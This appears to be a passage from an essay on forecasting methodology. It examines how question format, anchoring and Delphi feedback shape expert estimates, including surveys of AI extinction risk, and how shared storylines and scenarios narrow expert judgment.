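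Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) object to more basic features of the survey than the choice between such variants. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that machine intelligence will be built, and that the survey as a whole was about how much to worry, with no careful analysis of the risk. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions gave no mechanism for extinction.

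The complaint about the assumption is fair for the question with five outcomes, but none of the three extinction questions contains it, and their medians are no lower. Van Erven's objection is harder to assess. Naming a mechanism would at least tell readers what respondents had in mind, although the one variant that nearly did so got slightly higher answers. Grace told the magazine it was worth finding out whether most AI researchers consider the danger real. The survey is better suited to that more modest aim than to measuring the danger.

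AI Impacts also acknowledges that the phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" lets respondents count outcomes in which nobody dies. Some respondents mentioned such outcomes in their written comments. Newspaper headlines about a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity omitted this phrase. How much of the 5 per cent refers to extinction is unknown.

### Five per cent or one in fifteen million

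Those answers were all percentages, but the Forecasting Research Institute also tried another format on the public, and the result surprised its own staff. It surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risks and published the figures in its 2023 report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI.

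In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample read ten reference probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for human extinction by 2100 was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller than 5 per cent. The median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller than 2 per cent.

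The follow-up changed both the format and the list of examples, so it is unclear which one mattered. One online critic blamed the list, arguing that a person who has just read about lightning and presidents has very small numbers in mind. Another blamed the format, arguing that people see percentages mostly in elections and weather forecasts, where they run from about 5 to 95, and see "1 in X" mostly in lotteries. They agreed on a test that would pair the same list with percentages and a milder list with "1 in X", which would need only four groups of respondents.

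Anchoring could have affected both surveys. A scale from 0 to 100 also supplies numbers, and 1 per cent is the smallest answer above zero that most people would think of writing. Other surveys of the American public that used percentages have produced broadly similar answers. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, the median estimates from 395 people were a 1, 5 and 20 per cent chance of human extinction over 50, 100 and 500 years. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was around 1 per cent, but the researchers put the median at about 15 per cent. These repeated results reflect the percentage format, so they can't count as independent support for the level of the estimates.

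The proportions between the graduates' answers changed little. AI made up two fifths of the total risk in one format (2 per cent out of 5) and half in the other. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec saw a similar pattern in experiments on prices in 2003. An arbitrary number set the overall level of what people would pay, but people still priced better and worse items sensibly relative to one another. If the same is true of risk estimates, an organiser can trust a panel's ranking of dangers more than its estimate of any one danger.

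The smaller answers were probably not the more considered ones, even though those respondents had seen examples of small probabilities. A typical mammal species lasts something like a million years, which implies about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 77-year period. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their natural risk is presumably lower. But 1 in 15 million is over a thousand times lower than the typical rate, before adding any risk from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. The graduates probably compared extinction with the examples on the list and judged it less likely than a newborn becoming president, without calculating anything. The respondents who answered 5 per cent may not have calculated anything either, and the record of past species can't be used to test their figure.

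### Whether experts would move as far

The dispute matters because the figure for AI researchers is also a percentage. If the scale produced their 5 per cent, another questionnaire might produce one in several thousand. AI Impacts gives several reasons for doubting this. Someone whose real guess is one in a million, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5. Many respondents also gave 10 per cent or far more, and those answers can't all be clumsy attempts at a tiny number. Grace adds that the huge gap has appeared only once, as far as she knows, and that researchers who have thought a great deal about the social effects of advanced machines give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. If reflection and some familiarity with rare events lowered people's estimates to 1 in 30 million, those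 who have reflected most should give lower figures.

These arguments are strong against the idea that respondents had a tiny number in mind and mistranslated it, but weaker against anchoring, in which respondents have no number in mind and make one up when asked. Such a respondent can easily choose 5, which sounds small without sounding dismissive. The comparison with people who have thought a lot about AI also has another possible explanation, since people who already find AI dangerous are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

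An employee of the institute, speaking personally, made a similar argument about its tournament, expecting the effect to be weaker among the participants than among the public. Most of the experts already had opinions, and the superforecasters, generalists with a record of top accuracy on short-range questions, were used to handling probabilities. A critic accepted both points but replied that nobody knew how much weaker the effect would be. The tournament's median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. If a change of format lowered the experts' median a hundredfold, a small fraction of the shift it caused among the public, 3 per cent would become about 1 in 3,300.

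Prior opinions are also an imperfect defence against the effects of question format. The tournament's organisers supplied earlier expert estimates, where any existed, before participants gave their own, and many AI researchers will have heard the 5 per cent figure from previous surveys. People who recall a number first given in the percentage format will give a consistent answer in any format. Their consistency then shows that they remember the figure, which the scale may still have influenced.

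Grace and colleagues accept that much of this applies to their own results. They write that the large effects of seemingly minor wording changes suggest that even the average answer to a particular question is not an accurate guide. They suspect that quantitative training makes their respondents less susceptible to these effects than the public, but they have not tested this with a list of rare events.

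### Formats for small probabilities

Neither the critics nor the defenders can show which wording is more accurate, because nobody can score a forecast of human extinction. Forecasts of dates are a little easier to check. The AI Impacts survey used both formats for 39 narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or building a payment site from scratch, and respondents expected 33 of them to have at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Comparing the two formats on achievements that have since become feasible would be a start, but not a clean test. The format that supplies probabilities always produces earlier estimates, so if progress turned out faster than most people expected, that format would look more accurate simply because its estimates are earlier.

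The Brier score, the usual scoring rule, is part of the difficulty with rare events. A forecaster who reports *q* when the true probability is *p* receives an average penalty (*q* − *p*)² larger than one who reports *p*. Reporting 1 per cent when the truth is one in a million adds 0.0001 to the expected penalty. Reporting 50 per cent when the truth is 60 per cent adds a hundred times as much, although the first estimate is wrong by a factor of ten thousand. Tournament participants therefore have almost no reason to distinguish a small chance from a tiny one. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, penalizes these errors more heavily. With natural logarithms, reporting 1 per cent when the truth is one in a million adds 0.010 to the expected penalty, and the reverse adds 0.082, compared with 0.0001 for either under the Brier score.

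Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) anticipated both parts of this problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They wanted scoring rules that reward fine distinctions among very small probabilities, and answer options that let people express those distinctions. They also proposed training in simulated worlds, where participants could practise judging chances below 1 per cent. The institute later listed better ways to elicit low-probability forecasts among its next research topics in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

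Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) include finer answer scales among the things that make geopolitical forecasts more accurate, but their work concerned events with ordinary chances of happening and may not carry over to chances of one in thousands. Words are certainly too coarse for chances that small. *Words or Numbers?* (2025), an experiment on how people react to stated risks, used phrases that the UN's climate panel defines by ranges. "Unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 33 per cent, so it fits both of the graduates' answers about extinction. Even "exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 1 per cent.

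Survey instructions can also give too little guidance on very small probabilities. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gave respondents either fixed dates or fixed probabilities. For the fixed dates, the instructions explained what 0, 50 and 100 per cent mean and described anything between 0 and 50 as less likely than not, which doesn't help a respondent who wants to say one in ten thousand. A list of rare events would help but would also introduce anchors, so the organisers would have to vary the list between respondents and measure how much it shifts their answers.

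Researchers could compare formats properly on rare events that happen quickly and often enough to count, such as unusual weather at a particular station or the failure of a particular bank within a month. Telling a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one that is practically zero takes about 3,000 such questions. If each event had a 1 in 1,000 chance and the events were independent, there would be only a 5 per cent probability that none of them happened. That is a lot of questions for one panel but not for several panels together. The same people should also answer in both formats, so that differences between people are not mistaken for effects of the format. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) did this for ordinary quantities in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. In surveys some weeks apart, 1,147 people forecast the same quantities once by giving probabilities and once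 by giving values. The AI researchers' estimates differed by 17 years between these two formats.

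## What feedback between Delphi rounds does to opinions and accuracy

Even if a Delphi questionnaire contains no numbers, panellists get an anchor after the first round, when the organisers send them the panel's median. They have better reason to heed that median than a number from a rigged wheel of fortune, because it summarises the views of informed colleagues. A few researchers have tested how far people will follow a made-up median.

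### False medians

In 1977 an experimenter gave a Delphi questionnaire of thirty factual statements to two groups of thirty US Air Force officers who were studying for business degrees. One group received falsified statistics on fifteen of the statements and the other group on the remaining fifteen, so each group served as a control for the other. The officers largely ended up at the figures the experimenter had picked, and extra rounds brought them closer. A questionnaire about values, given to other officers, produced much the same result.

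Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, gave false group feedback to people estimating the areas of irregular shapes, all of whom had more than enough mathematics to do it reasonably well. Most of them still moved toward the made-up group answer, and more so with each round. Tolon concluded that expertise in the subject is not enough to make someone a good Delphi panellist.

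The two experiments found different effects on confidence. Officers who received false figures became less sure of their answers overall, while Tolon's panellists mostly became surer as the rounds went on. The second result is more worrying for anyone who commissions a forecast, because organisers who ask for confidence ratings at the end would get high ones from people they had misled.

Nobody had told the panellists in either experiment that the statistics were false. They may have treated the statistics as evidence, so neither experiment proves that they were timid. But the procedure clearly doesn't protect against a bad median. A panellist can't tell whether the median is wrong because somebody invented it or because the first-round answers share an error, and will probably follow it in either case.

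### The 75 per cent mark

Real feedback changes fewer people's answers. *Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) reports on five Delphi surveys of 628 psychiatrists, psychologists, nurses, occupational therapists and social workers, with one survey for each profession. Participants judged which aspects of daily functioning are relevant when clinicians assess or treat people with schizophrenia. In the second round, each participant marked between 160 and 184 categories as relevant or not. In the third, they marked them again while seeing their own earlier answers and the percentage of the panel that had called each category relevant.

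Almost nine in ten of the roughly 107,600 ratings stayed the same, and half of the participants changed fewer than 8 per cent of theirs. Support usually rose further in the third round for categories that at least 75 per cent of the panel had called relevant, and usually fell for the rest. The odds of gaining support were 15 times higher in the first group. Age, gender, profession, experience and region explained none of the changes.

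Barrios and colleagues describe the fall in support for categories below 75 per cent as a shift against the group's opinion, but their percentages suggest that people were simply dropping doubtful categories. For these categories, 13.7 per cent of ratings switched into line with the group, 39.9 per cent were out of line in both rounds, and 6.2 per cent switched out of line. So 53.6 per cent were out of line to begin with, which is hardly possible if "the group's opinion" means the majority's. The figures fit if the researchers counted every category below 75 per cent as one the group had rejected. The 13.7 per cent would then be people who gave up a category they had earlier supported. The instructions had asked for as short a list as possible, so a nurse who had ticked a doubtful category and then learned that 40 per cent of her colleagues had left it out could sensibly drop it.

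All five panels received feedback, so nobody knows how many ratings would have changed on a second look alone. But random changes would have pulled the popular categories down toward the middle, and these categories rose instead, probably because of the feedback.

Opinion turned at 75 per cent agreement, which is also the usual threshold for consensus. Barrios and colleagues report that Delphi organisers have accepted anything from 50 to 97 per cent agreement as consensus, with a median of 75, and that many set no threshold in advance. An organiser who feeds back percentages and then applies a threshold of 75 will tend to get a clear result, partly because the feedback itself raises agreement on items just above the threshold and lowers it on items just below.

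Panellists themselves tend to give more thoughtful reasons for changing their scores. In three surveys on treating anal, gastric and prostate cancer, patients and health professionals could write a reason whenever they moved a score across a threshold of importance. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change* reports that they often moved a score after putting themselves in someone else's position, as a surgeon might on seeing what patients care about. That is a legitimate use of feedback when the question is what matters to whom. However, the panellists' explanations are weaker evidence of why people change their scores, since the estate agents in the anchoring experiment were also sure that the asking price had not influenced them.

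### Consensus from random answers

A simple rule is enough to produce agreement. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, simulated three-round surveys in which each expert revises by the formula

new rating = *c* × (cluster mean) + (1 − *c*) × (old rating).

The cluster is the expert's subgroup of the panel, and *c* measures how strongly the expert conforms to it. If *c* is 0, the expert's rating doesn't change, and if it is 1, the expert adopts the cluster's average. With a *c* of one half, an expert who gave a rating of 2 in a cluster averaging 5 moves to 3.5.

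The cluster's average doesn't change, just as it didn't when the five cost estimates moved halfway to their mean. After two revisions with a *c* of one half, every expert's distance from the average is a quarter of its original size and the variance is a sixteenth. The formula doesn't take into account evidence or the right answer. Simulated experts who begin with random ratings therefore converge as quickly as experts who begin with good ones, and the organisers can report a consensus that has no basis in evidence.

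How much consensus a Delphi study reports depends on how it measures consensus. Birko and colleagues compared nine indices and measured how much each depends on conformity, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much more often pairs of experts agree than they would by chance, scored 0.504. The interquartile range scored only 0.083, but it is still not a safe choice for dates because it shrinks in proportion as the answers move closer together. It fell by half when the seven desalination experts moved halfway to their median.

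A percentage threshold and kappa can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same answers. Suppose twenty experts judge ten technologies, and for each one 18 say it will reach the market by 2035 and two say it won't. The panel passes a 75 per cent threshold every time, and any two experts agree on about 81 per cent of the technologies on average. But people who said yes at random nine times in ten would agree 82 per cent of the time, so kappa is (0.8105 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about −0.05, which means no agreement beyond chance. Both results are correct, because the experts are generally optimistic but have no common view about which technologies have better prospects. A ministry choosing among the ten needs to know about that lack of a common view, but will usually hear only that the experts are optimistic.

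### Whether the median improves

Agreement would matter less if the rounds reliably made the panel more accurate. RAND tested this in 1968, mostly on students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who answered almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students knew little about these subjects, and their answers to a single question often differed by a factor of ten thousand. Between rounds they saw the median and quartiles of the group's answers.

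After one round of feedback, the median was closer to the truth on 89 questions, further away on 51 and unchanged on 80. None of the eleven groups had a median that got worse more often than it got better. Dalkey, who ran the programme, considered this the basic argument for Delphi but did not find the size of the gain particularly impressive. The answers converged much more than their accuracy improved.

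Answering the questions a second time without feedback did not make either group more accurate. The first group improved on nine questions and got worse on nine, and the second improved on four and got worse on seven. In a third round, with feedback, the first group improved on six questions and got worse on six, while the second improved on nine and got worse on five. With twenty questions per group, such counts vary a good deal by chance.

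Dalkey also tried to explain the improvement, since a median doesn't change when people merely move toward it. He divided each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. Holdouts were on average closer to the truth from the start, so a group's mean can improve when swingers move toward it. If four experts keep dates averaging 2040 and four others, averaging 2030, move halfway to the group's mean of 2035, the swingers now average 2032.5 and the group 2036.25. If the true date is 2041, the group's mean is now 1.25 years closer to it.

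This explained some of the improvement, and Dalkey proposed a second force for the rest. The distance of a student's answer from the median had by far the strongest effect on how much the student changed it, which Dalkey called the pull of the median. But among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more, which he called the pull of the true. If two panellists answer 2028 and 2040 and then learn that the median is 2034, both are six years away from it. If the true date is 2041, though, the first is 13 years out and the second only one. Going by Dalkey's data, the first will on average move further, so the group drifts toward the right answer even though nobody knows what it is.

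Dalkey couldn't explain how the pull of the true worked. The obvious possible explanation is confidence, since people with poor grounds for an answer may partly realize this and give up the answer more readily when others disagree. The equal networks in Becker's experiments improved in a similar way, because accurate people revised less.

Dalkey found that feedback made the spread of a group's answers a less reliable guide to its accuracy. In the first round, a group's error rose in proportion to the spread, so a narrow spread was a reasonable sign of accuracy. After feedback, the error was larger for any given spread, and Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". The first-round spread is therefore a better guide to how far to trust a median, although most Delphi reports show the spread from the last round.

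Of these tests, Campbell's doctoral study, which Dalkey summarises, came closest to actual forecasting. Graduate students, some with business experience, made short-range forecasts of 16 economic indices. By the fourth round, the Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indices, and groups free to choose their own methods were more accurate on two. Campbell then had the groups discuss a few of the indices face to face and agree on an answer. This made the forecasts worse in three of four cases for one Delphi group and four of five for the other. The other groups, which had been free to talk all along, mostly gained from the discussion.

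### Reasons, percentiles and facts

Organisers send back at least statistics, and they usually add the written reasons of panellists with outlying answers. In RAND's first trial of sharing reasons, answers were most accurate in round two and got worse once reasons began to circulate. In a second trial, a group that wrote and received reasons made estimates no more accurate than those of a group that received only statistics.

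Later evidence is mixed. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment by Best in which a Delphi group that received both statistics and reasons was more accurate than one that received only statistics. Barrios and colleagues report that in a 1996 experiment by Gene Rowe and George Wright, people changed their opinions less when they received reasons than when they received statistics. The two results are compatible if people who read reasons change their opinions less but make better changes. RAND's null result may also be partly due to the task, since students guessing about telephones in Africa usually have only other guesses to offer as reasons.

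Dalkey hoped to weaken the pull of the median by giving panellists a different kind of feedback. Instead of the median and quartiles, each would learn only their own position in the distribution, for instance that 80 per cent of the panel had given a lower figure. They could then see whether their answer was unusual but would have no number to aim at. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tried this on twenty general-knowledge questions and found it no better than the ordinary feedback.

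In the same study, adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles did improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and people changed more of their answers. A year earlier, Dalkey had remarked that adding more opinions might soon stop helping in a way that adding hard information would not. This is the clearest positive result in the RAND series, and it has little to do with consensus, since a fact, unlike the median, also gives holdouts a reason to change their answers.

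### Sackman's attack and the reviews

RAND, which developed the Delphi method, also published its harshest criticism. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) compared conventional Delphi surveys with professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments with human subjects, and judged the technique "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated". He thought it might be useful as an informal way to generate ideas, but otherwise wanted organisers to use properly tested questionnaires instead until experiments had established Delphi's principles.

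Delphi's defenders answered Sackman within a year or so. Peter Goldschmidt granted that many Delphi surveys were badly run but argued that this did not discredit the method. That is fair, but a method that organisers often run badly is still a risky choice for a ministry that has to hire one of them. The futurist Joseph Coates thought that Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi's value lies in deliberation and not in producing data. Coates thereby gives up the claim that matters here, that the median date at the end has special authority.

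In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments comparing Delphi panels with other kinds of groups. Delphi did better than "statistical groups", whose members answer independently and have their answers averaged, in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. Compared with groups that simply met and talked, it did better in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. They found no consistent evidence that it did better than other structured procedures.

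Delphi's twelve wins in fourteen comparisons are unlikely to be luck. If the two methods were equally good, Delphi would do at least that well about 0.6 per cent of the time. It would win at least five of six comparisons 11 per cent of the time, so the evidence that it beats ordinary meetings is weaker than organisers tend to assume. These counts also don't measure the size of the gain, which was small in RAND's own data.

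Rowe and Wright's other reservation matters more for technology forecasts. The laboratory versions of Delphi differ from the procedure RAND had in mind, so a result about one may not hold for the other. Many laboratory panels were students answering almanac questions, whereas a panel on desalination would consist of specialists answering a question that nobody can yet look up. According to *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, printed alongside the review, there are few validation studies, and these often fail to describe the conditions that matter. Sackman's demand for experiments has therefore been only partly met. Delphi usually beats a plain average on questions with known answers, but nobody has shown much about how it does on dates twenty years away.

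### Who changes their mind

Later studies have focused on which panellists change their forecasts rather than whether panels improve. In 2011 Fergus Bolger and colleagues studied Delphi panels forecasting Australian rules football matches. Panellists who lacked confidence in their forecasts were more likely to change them, as the "pull of the true" requires. Bolger and colleagues judged the forecasts against expert pundits' expectations instead of the results, because a match can go against the best available arguments. This is a sensible way to measure reasoning, but it assumes that the pundits reason well.

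Comparing real panels of five and nine people with reasonable statistical power takes about 840 participants, because each panel counts as one observation. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, instead gave 252 people simulated panels, so that each person counted separately. Participants answered ten yes-or-no questions about coming events, such as whether China and the United States would resume trade talks, and wrote down a reason and a confidence level. They then saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, which an earlier group of thirty people had supplied. Two thirds of those answers contradicted the participant's own. Some participants saw the same reason in different words from everyone on a given side, and others saw three different reasons.

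Participants rarely changed their answers. Even in the condition with the most changes, they altered just over one answer in ten. People changed their minds less often in panels of ten than in panels of seven, but more often again as panels grew to 19, a pattern no one had predicted. Neither panel size nor the variety of reasons had a detectable effect on accuracy, and changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out. Unlike in the football study, confidence did not predict who would change, but people who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking changed more.

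The cancelling out is more encouraging than it looks, because it implies that participants who started out wrong were more likely to switch than those who started out right. Most participants were initially right on eight of the ten questions, and they were evenly split on the other two. The simulated majority always contradicted the participant, so it was usually wrong. If right and wrong participants had been equally easy to sway, changes for the worse would have outnumbered changes for the better. If 65 per cent of people start out right, for example, the changes balance only when those who are wrong switch nearly twice as often as those who are right. Confidence didn't cause this difference, but the quality of the reasons may have.

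There are also reasons not to read too much into the stubbornness. Answers were yes or no, so someone who went from 80 to 55 per cent sure of an answer counted as unmoved. Participants also did not know how confident or expert the others were. Bolger and colleagues note that opinions shift a good deal more in ordinary Delphi surveys, and suspect that their own task or participants explain the difference.

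Only two earlier studies had compared Delphi panels of different sizes. A 1982 study compared panels of 3, 7 and 11 people and found slightly lower accuracy and higher confidence in the larger ones. A 1975 study found no consistent pattern among panels of 5 to 11. Neither study had enough panels to detect even a large effect, so the usual recommendations about panel size rest mostly on custom.

Large panels with varied views also give members more to read, and tired readers might simply follow the majority. In *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, Belton, Wright and colleagues measured the same 252 people's mental workload with a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The median was 53, about the same as for ordinary computer work, and they found no evidence that panels of up to 19 overload or discourage their members. Participants in panels of 19 reported about seven points more workload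 when the reasons were varied than when they were repetitive, but the other four panel sizes showed no such difference. With five comparisons, at least one difference like this would appear by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

Answering ten short questions takes little effort compared with national technology surveys, some of which involve thousands of panellists and long lists of topics. Panellists who tire of those surveys can leave, and Belton and colleagues cite evidence that when many people drop out, dissenters are more likely to be among them. This can create a consensus even if nobody changes their mind. If the desalination experts who answered 2046 and 2060 do not return the second questionnaire, leaving five, the median falls from 2034 to 2032 and the interquartile range shrinks from sixteen years to seven. An organiser can guard against this by comparing only the people who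 answered both rounds, as Barrios and colleagues did when they set aside the 149 experts who left.

### When revision helps

For yes-or-no forecasts, the condition under which a round of revision helps fits in one line. Let *p* be the share of the panel that is right at first, *a* the rate at which right panellists switch to the wrong answer, and *b* the rate at which wrong panellists switch to the right one. The share that is right changes by

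(1 − *p*)*b* − *pa*,

which is positive when *b*/*a* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*).

Unlike the feedback in Bolger's simulated panels, real feedback puts pressure only on the minority. Suppose that in each round a fifth of the minority switches to the majority view and 2 per cent of the majority switches the other way. If 70 per cent of the panel starts out right, that share rises to 74.6 per cent after one round. If only 30 per cent starts out right, it falls to 25.4 per cent. Because feedback enlarges the majority, Delphi looks good on easy questions but reduces accuracy when most experts are mistaken.

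A panel can overturn a mistaken majority only if the people in that majority waver more than the people who are right. If 30 per cent of the panel is right, and 5 per cent of them give in while 10 per cent of a less confident majority changes sides, the share that is right rises to 35.5 per cent. This requires confidence to go with accuracy, and Dalkey's data suggest that the link is unreliable. The correlation between his students' self-ratings and their accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.65 across groups, and the students who rated themselves highest were never, as a subgroup, more accurate than the whole group. A group's average self-rating was a better guide, since the group tended to be nearly right on questions where it felt sure.

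Technology panels may be in a worse position than Dalkey's students. On a desalination panel, engineers who all reason from the fall in solar prices are likely to be confident because the story is familiar, whether or not it applies, while the only expert on brine disposal may be less sure of an argument that no one else has made. Here the less confident members are right. Showing them the group's median will move them toward it, and showing them confidence ratings would move them faster.

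A new fact can give panellists a reason to reconsider, regardless of who feels sure. If the organisers circulate the measured cost of brine disposal at three existing plants, the engineers have something to reconsider even though the median is on their side. The 1970 experiment is encouraging on this point, but it used general-knowledge questions whose answers were already on record, so the experimenters could tell which facts were relevant. Organisers who choose facts for a panel on the water price of 2040 have to guess, and if they share the panel's favourite story, they will probably pick facts that fit it.

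## How shared storylines and ready-made scenarios narrow expert judgment

The organisers of an expert panel often believe the same storyline as the engineers they consult, because they read the same journals and price reports and go to the same conferences. They also tend to recruit through people they know. A ministry may ask a professional society for names, and the experts it names then suggest colleagues, many of whom have worked on the same projects. If the first few recruits all reason about desalination from the fall in solar prices, recruiting more people this way will mostly add others who do the same.

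Technical fields also have reasons to keep such stories going. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente reviewed the research on this in a 2006 article, *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*. Laboratories and start-ups need money years before they have anything to sell, so they promise results, and investors and ministries act on the promises. Once a ministry has funded a programme on cheap desalination, the promised price becomes a target, and engineers who doubt it in public may put their own funding at risk. Warnings spread for similar reasons, since critics also have to win support over a technology that does not exist yet. A shared expectation can help a field even when it is wrong, because suppliers, researchers and customers can prepare for the same thing. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate.

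Where the organisers recruit also affects how sure the panel is. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied missile guidance, described a "certainty trough". People who work directly on a technology know its problems and have some doubts. People who are committed to it but rely on others' results have the fewest doubts, and outsiders and opponents have the most. On this account, a panel of programme managers and consultants would be surer than one from the laboratory. But laboratory people have biases too. Gerhard Tichy, who analysed an Austrian technology Delphi in 2004, found that people who rated themselves top experts on a topic were more optimistic about it than people who knew less. Tichy thought this was because they were personally involved and underestimated the obstacles to putting an invention into use.

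### What a group talks about

Experts who have different evidence may never bring it up. In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom had the most good qualities. When every member had read all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the experimenters split the candidate's good points among the members, so that the group had all the information but no single member did. Only 18 per cent of these chose the best candidate. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 studies of this kind in 2012 and found that groups with split information were eight times less likely to find the best option.

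Part of the reason is simple arithmetic, as Stasser and Titus pointed out. Suppose each panellist mentions any given fact he or she knows with probability *p*. A fact that *k* people know then comes up with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each of seven desalination experts independently has a 20 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all seven has a 79 per cent chance of coming up, and one known only to the brine specialist has a 20 per cent chance. If livelier discussion raises each expert's chance to 40 per cent, those figures become 97 and 40 per cent, so the gap barely narrows.

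Delphi surveys only partly solve this problem. If the brine specialist answers 2060, which is outside the middle half of the answers, she gets to explain herself. But if she is unusually hopeful about membranes as well as worried about brine, she may answer 2036, and then nobody will ask her. Organisers could avoid this by asking everyone for reasons. But in *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys*, Belton, Cuhls and Wright (2022) found that organisers seldom asked for reasons, and had problems summarising them and passing them on when they did. These surveys averaged about 2,000 participants and had up to about 450 items. The reviewers suspect that politics is partly responsible, because some sponsors mainly want to show that many experts took part.

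### A small stock of futures

Organisers of a scenario workshop write the storylines before participants arrive, often by combining just two forces with two settings each, which gives four stories. Suppose they have listed eight forces that could affect the price of desalinated water. Those forces form 28 possible pairs, and with two settings each they can combine in 256 ways, of which the participants see four. If brine disposal is not one of the two chosen forces, the writers may well treat it as solved in all four stories, which would then share the same mistake despite looking very different from one another.

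The stories also resemble those in other workshops. For their 2012 review, *Scenario Archetypes*, Dexter Hunt and colleagues collected more than 450 scenarios from 1997 to 2011. They placed more than 160 of them in six types that the Global Scenario Group had devised in 1997. In these types, markets carry on as before, governments reform, society breaks down, the rich retreat behind walls, people return to small self-sufficient communities, or a new and sustainable economy emerges.

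The review is weaker evidence of recycling than it seems, since the researchers started with the six types and looked for scenarios that fitted. Sufficiently broad types will fit almost any story about the future. Hunt and colleagues also regarded the convergence as useful, because well-known types come with detailed narratives that others have already worked out. This is convenient for a town that wants a lively discussion, but less helpful to a panel that wants to know what is specific to desalination, since none of the six types has much to do with membranes. In *Scenario Planning and Foresight*, Wright, O'Brien and colleagues write that foresight tools can challenge business-as-usual thinking but can also narrow what managers expect.

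### Why a detailed story seems likelier

Adding detail to a story can only make it less probable, since more things have to happen, but people often judge the more detailed story more likely. Tversky and Kahneman tested this in July 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts and many of them users of scenarios. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. A second pair of questions showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with a 30 per cent drop in American oil consumption put at 0.22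 per cent and the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36 per cent.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people confuse the chance of an invasion and a suspension with the chance of a suspension if there is an invasion. If the chance of an invasion is 1 per cent and the chance of a suspension after one is 40 per cent, the chance of both is 1 per cent multiplied by 40 per cent, or 0.4 per cent. But in their account, the 40 per cent is easier to think about and acts as an anchor that pulls the estimate up. Another of their experiments fits this account. Asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58 per cent of students thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, only 29 per cent made the error.

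The forecasters in Istanbul have a reasonable defence. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. On this view, the people who saw only the question about diplomatic relations made the mistake, because they may not have thought of Poland as a way for relations to break down, and the longer version usefully suggested it to the other group. The two averages are inconsistent either way, but the experiment can't show which was closer to the truth. Scenarios improve judgment by reminding people of possibilities if the short question produced estimates that were too low, but they distort it if the longer question produced estimates that were too high.

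Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object to using them as the main way of judging probability, partly because a plan can usually fail in many more ways than it can succeed. Suppose a cheap desalination plant needs ten things to go right, each with an independent 90 per cent chance. A scenario in which all ten go right is easy to believe at every step, but its probability is only about 35 per cent. The scenarios in which something goes wrong each seem unlikely, but their combined probability is about 65 per cent.

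Careful wording helps only partly. Tversky and Kahneman found that people made fewer conjunction errors when asked how many people out of a hundred fit each description. But *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a pre-registered replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, reports that where the effect occurs, this wording does not remove it.

### What scenario exercises do to experts

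In 1993 Schoemaker suggested using the bias to partly offset another, people's tendency to set ranges too narrow. If a detailed story makes an extreme outcome seem more likely, then thinking through several contrasting stories should make people widen their ranges. Schoemaker's business students did widen their ranges for quantities such as market share after working with scenarios. But the study had no control group, so they might have done the same on a second look without scenarios.

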